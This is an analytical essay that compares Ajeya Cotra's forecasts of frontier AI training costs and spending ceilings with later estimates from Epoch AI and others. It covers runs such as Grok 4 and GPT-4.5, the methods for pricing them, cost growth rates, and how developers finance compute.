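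## What frontier training runs have cost since 2020

By late 2026, the most expensive training run with a public cost estimate was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so this is roughly $400 million in the 2020 dollars Cotra used, or 40% of the $1 billion she expected for 2025.

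Most of the far larger sums in news about AI cover more than the final training run, which is what Cotra priced. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, which includes experiments, synthetic data and abandoned models as well as final runs. The purchase price of a cluster also covers the use of its chips after the run ends. Industry capital expenditure pays for buildings and equipment that serve many customers for years. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts it at more than $400 billion in 2025 for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet combined.

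### Two ways to price a run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, priced runs in two ways. One adds the electricity bill to the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assumed that chips depreciate at the rate at which newer chips offer more computation per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. If V is the value of one chip when training starts, including its share of the server and network, and H is the total number of chip-hours, then

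hardware cost ≈ V × (H ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The last two factors come to 0.32, so a chip worth $30,000 costs about $1.10 for each hour of training. By this method, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

The other method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. It gives costs about twice as high on average, partly because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. Cotra also started from public rental prices, so the rental method matches her 2020 forecasts more closely. Her 2022 revision accounted for big companies' discounts, which brings her prices nearer to those of the depreciation method.

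The choice between rental prices and depreciation plus electricity matters most for Google, which designs its own chips. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, which first published Epoch AI's rental estimates, lists $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Depreciation and electricity come to only $30 million. The two methods agree for Grok 4. Renting Nvidia's H100 chips for a total of 246 million chip-hours at about $2 an hour comes to $490 million, and Epoch AI gets the same total from depreciation and electricity.

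### The starting level

The table compares Cotra's forecasts with the estimated cost, at rental prices, of the most expensive known training run of each year. Her figures are in 2020 dollars. The cost estimates through 2023 come from the AI Index.

| Year | Cotra's forecast | Most expensive known run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20 million | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | $4 million |
| 2021 | $80 million | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | $6 million |
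| 2022 | None given | PaLM (Google) | $12 million |
| 2023 | None given | Gemini Ultra (Google) | $191 million |
| 2024 | None given | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | $390 million |
| 2025 | $1 billion | Grok 4 (xAI) | $490 million |

GPT-4.5 counts as a 2024 run because OpenAI probably trained it between May and September of that year, several months before releasing it. Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. Each range leaves a 10% chance that the true value is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher, so if the three inputs are independent, the total has an 80% chance of lying between roughly $200 million and $750 million. On these assumptions, the run is very unlikely to have cost as much as $1.2 billion, Cotra's figure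 adjusted for inflation.

Cotra's forecasts were too high at every date she gave, by a factor of five for 2020, about 13 for 2021 and two and a half for 2025. Grok 4's cost is closer to her conservative estimate of $300 million for 2025 than to her best guess. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament guessed too low, since GPT-4.5 cost about ten times their median forecast for 2024.

Cotra's forecast also covered unreleased models, so secrecy could explain part of her overestimate. But according to figures OpenAI showed investors, it spent about $3 billion on training compute in 2024, and a hidden run of $1.2 billion would have used 40% of that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also think it likely that OpenAI either released its largest model of 2025 or built any unreleased commercial models on the same foundations as its public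 ones.

Executives' remarks about training costs are a poor substitute for estimates. Cottier and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Yet Anthropic's comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, suggest that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

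Training Grok 4 cost less than Cotra forecast but used slightly more computation, because hardware was cheaper than she had originally assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with the 4 × 10²⁶ that her original numbers imply for 2025. Each 2020 dollar bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times what she assumed in 2020 and a third of what she assumed after her 2022 revision. The estimates for Grok 4 are rough because they rely on xAI's vague public statements about how much it had scaled up training.

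### The growth rate

Spending had to quadruple every year until 2025 to rise from the cost of AlphaStar to $1 billion. Cottier and colleagues found that costs had grown more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), among 41 models that ranked in the top ten for training computation when they came out. Their estimate was 2.5-fold when they used rental prices, and about 3-fold when they left out models trained on Google's chips, whose costs are less certain. Extending the 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4's $40 million, they projected that a training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

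Later figures from the same organization are higher. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equal to 2.8-fold growth a year. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that chips have offered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Dividing five by 1.49 gives cost growth of 3.4-fold a year, which is consistent with the reported 3.5-fold. The cost of the record-setting runs in the table rose more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

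All of these rates are below fourfold, and the timing of the growth also differs from Cotra's forecast. She expected spending to grow quickly at first and then slow down. Her forecasts for the end of 2021 and for 2025 imply that it would roughly double each year in between. Actual costs barely moved in 2021 and then grew about threefold a year until Grok 4. Her forecast was furthest from actual costs around the time the tournament forecasters were criticizing it.

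Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow only 1.4-fold a year after 2025. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's cost, it will overtake her projection in the first half of 2027. At 3.5-fold a year, it would have done so in mid-2026.

Public estimates do not show whether that happened. A run costing $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion by late 2026 would have kept pace with those trends, but in September Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. *The price of the frontier*, a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, tracks the highest cost in Epoch AI's database. It shows a rise of only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, which is also consistent with Grok 4 being the most expensive run listed. Developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025, so a larger run could easily be missing from the data.

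Some evidence also suggests that final runs stopped growing for a while. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though the company's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that additional training after the initial phase greatly improved the model, and market pressure gave it little time to scale up that training. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

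Total company spending has kept rising much faster than Cotra's path. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. The cost of the largest training run would grow just as fast if it remained a fixed share of company spending.

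But these companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the operational supply at the end of 2025. Once their share cannot rise much further, their growth will depend on how fast the industry expands. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital expenditure by about 70% a year, which is much closer to Cotra's 40% than a tripling is.

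### How far the largest run is from the ceiling

American GDP was about $30.5 trillion in 2025, so Cotra's ceiling of 1% was about $305 billion, more than 600 times the cost of training Grok 4. The sums that approach or exceed that ceiling are for spending other than training runs.

| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run, 2025 | $490 million | 0.0016% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2025 (projected) | $9 billion | 0.03% |
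| OpenAI's computation for all purposes, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Cotra's ceiling for one run, 2026 | $320 billion | 1% |
| Capital expenditure of the five technology companies, 2026 (projected) | $800 billion | 2.5% |

Estimates of AI investment as a share of the economy vary with what they count. Epoch AI puts capital expenditure on AI in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP, but some of that money pays for data centers in other countries. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. The average from 2009 to 2024 was 1.3%, so the increase since the boom began is a little over 1% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment will average 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032 if developers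 complete the data centers now planned.

Final training runs account for a small share even of a developer's research spending. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the final runs behind released models with total spending on R&D compute at three companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. It was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about its video models, and without them it falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's R&D total leaves out hardware that the company owns, so the true share may be lower.

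OpenAI's 9.6% covers several models. GPT-4.5 alone took about 8% of the year's R&D compute, which is below Cotra's range of a tenth to a half, though that compute covered more than one project. The share would be lower still if the total included salaries and data, as Cotra's did. Her range fits GPT-4 better. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware for its whole development, including experiments, cost $90 million, a little over twice the cost of the final run.

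Even at these low shares, OpenAI could probably afford a run on Cotra's path in 2026. She projected $1.4 billion for that year, or about $1.8 billion at current prices. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computation for all purposes in 2026. If it devotes the same portion to R&D as it did in 2025, R&D will get about $28 billion, and 8% to 10% of that is $2.2 billion to $2.8 billion. The $320 billion ceiling is out of reach for now, since it is more than six times the company's total planned spending on computation.

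### Who could pay for larger runs

Cotra expected the money to come from the cash and borrowing power of large technology companies, but AI developers now raise it themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the company's filing for a public share sale that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. The amount on hand exceeds the roughly $100 billion that Cotra counted at Microsoft or Alphabet in 2019. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computation at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports a lower total. Even the lower total equals about 14 years of spending at Anthropic's recent rate.

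Lenders have also been willing to finance a young company. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the program. Most of that debt depends on support from larger companies. Investors lent $30 billion for chips with a guarantee from the chip designer Broadcom, and charged 5.75% interest on most of it. They lent another $4.5 billion without the guarantee, at 8.5%.

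These loans are weaker evidence about the ceiling than their size suggests, because a company that can borrow $50 billion for equipment can't necessarily borrow that much for a single training run. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips or lease them to someone else. A training run leaves only a model, which may lose most of its value when a competitor releases a better one.

The financing has also become more fragile. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five technology companies' combined capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. He warns that the new financing arrangements add debt and hide some of the companies' obligations.

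Cotra tied borrowing to market value, so if the borrowers' shares fell by a quarter, they could also borrow a quarter less, which would set her spending path back by about ten months. A longer loss of confidence would set it back further, because developers whose costs triple every year have to keep raising new money.

### Two retrospective verdicts

In 2025, John Crox re-ran Davidson's version of the model with Epoch AI's measured trends. Davidson had assumed that computation and algorithms together improve about 2.5-fold a year, and Crox raised this to about 12-fold. That change alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to 2034. When Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, the average date across the scenarios became 2030.

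Spending growth was only part of the faster trend. Crox modeled spending as growing about 2.5-fold a year, with slower growth from 2025 onward because a few more years at the earlier pace would have cost each leading developer hundreds of billions of dollars. The exercise therefore supports a higher growth rate around 2025 but does little to test the spending ceiling.

Astral Codex Ten used Crox's comparison when it judged Cotra close on spending and attributed her late date to her estimate of algorithmic progress. The judgment on spending is fair for the level in 2025, but for growth it depends on a different definition from Cotra's. The post counts money for chips and data centers as willingness to spend, and treats the length of training runs as a separate factor that it says Cotra ignored. Cotra priced computation by the hour, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much and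 is already included in her spending. Longer runs account for part of the growth in costs that Cottier and colleagues measured, which falls from 2.4-fold to twofold once they divide out the lengthening.

The periods don't match either. Crox's measurements come mostly from 2020 to 2025, when Cotra forecast that spending would more than double each year on average, but the post's example, a yearly multiple of 1.4, is her rate for later years. The post also uses 3.6 for both the measured yearly growth in computation and the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected. Only the first use fits the arithmetic, since 3.6 times a threefold gain from algorithms gives roughly the 10.7 that the post reports as the actual total. Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.4, so her forecast was further from the measured trend than the post suggests.

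Whether algorithms account for more of the error in Cotra's forecast than spending also depends on which growth rate for spending is right. Suppose the measured trends continue for five years from 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year, instead of Cotra's 1.3-fold, her estimate of effective computation would be about 65 times too low. If spending grew 2.4-fold a year, instead of 1.4-fold, it would be about 14 times too low. At the 3.5-fold growth in Epoch AI's latest figures, the error from spending would be more than 90-fold, larger than the error from algorithms.
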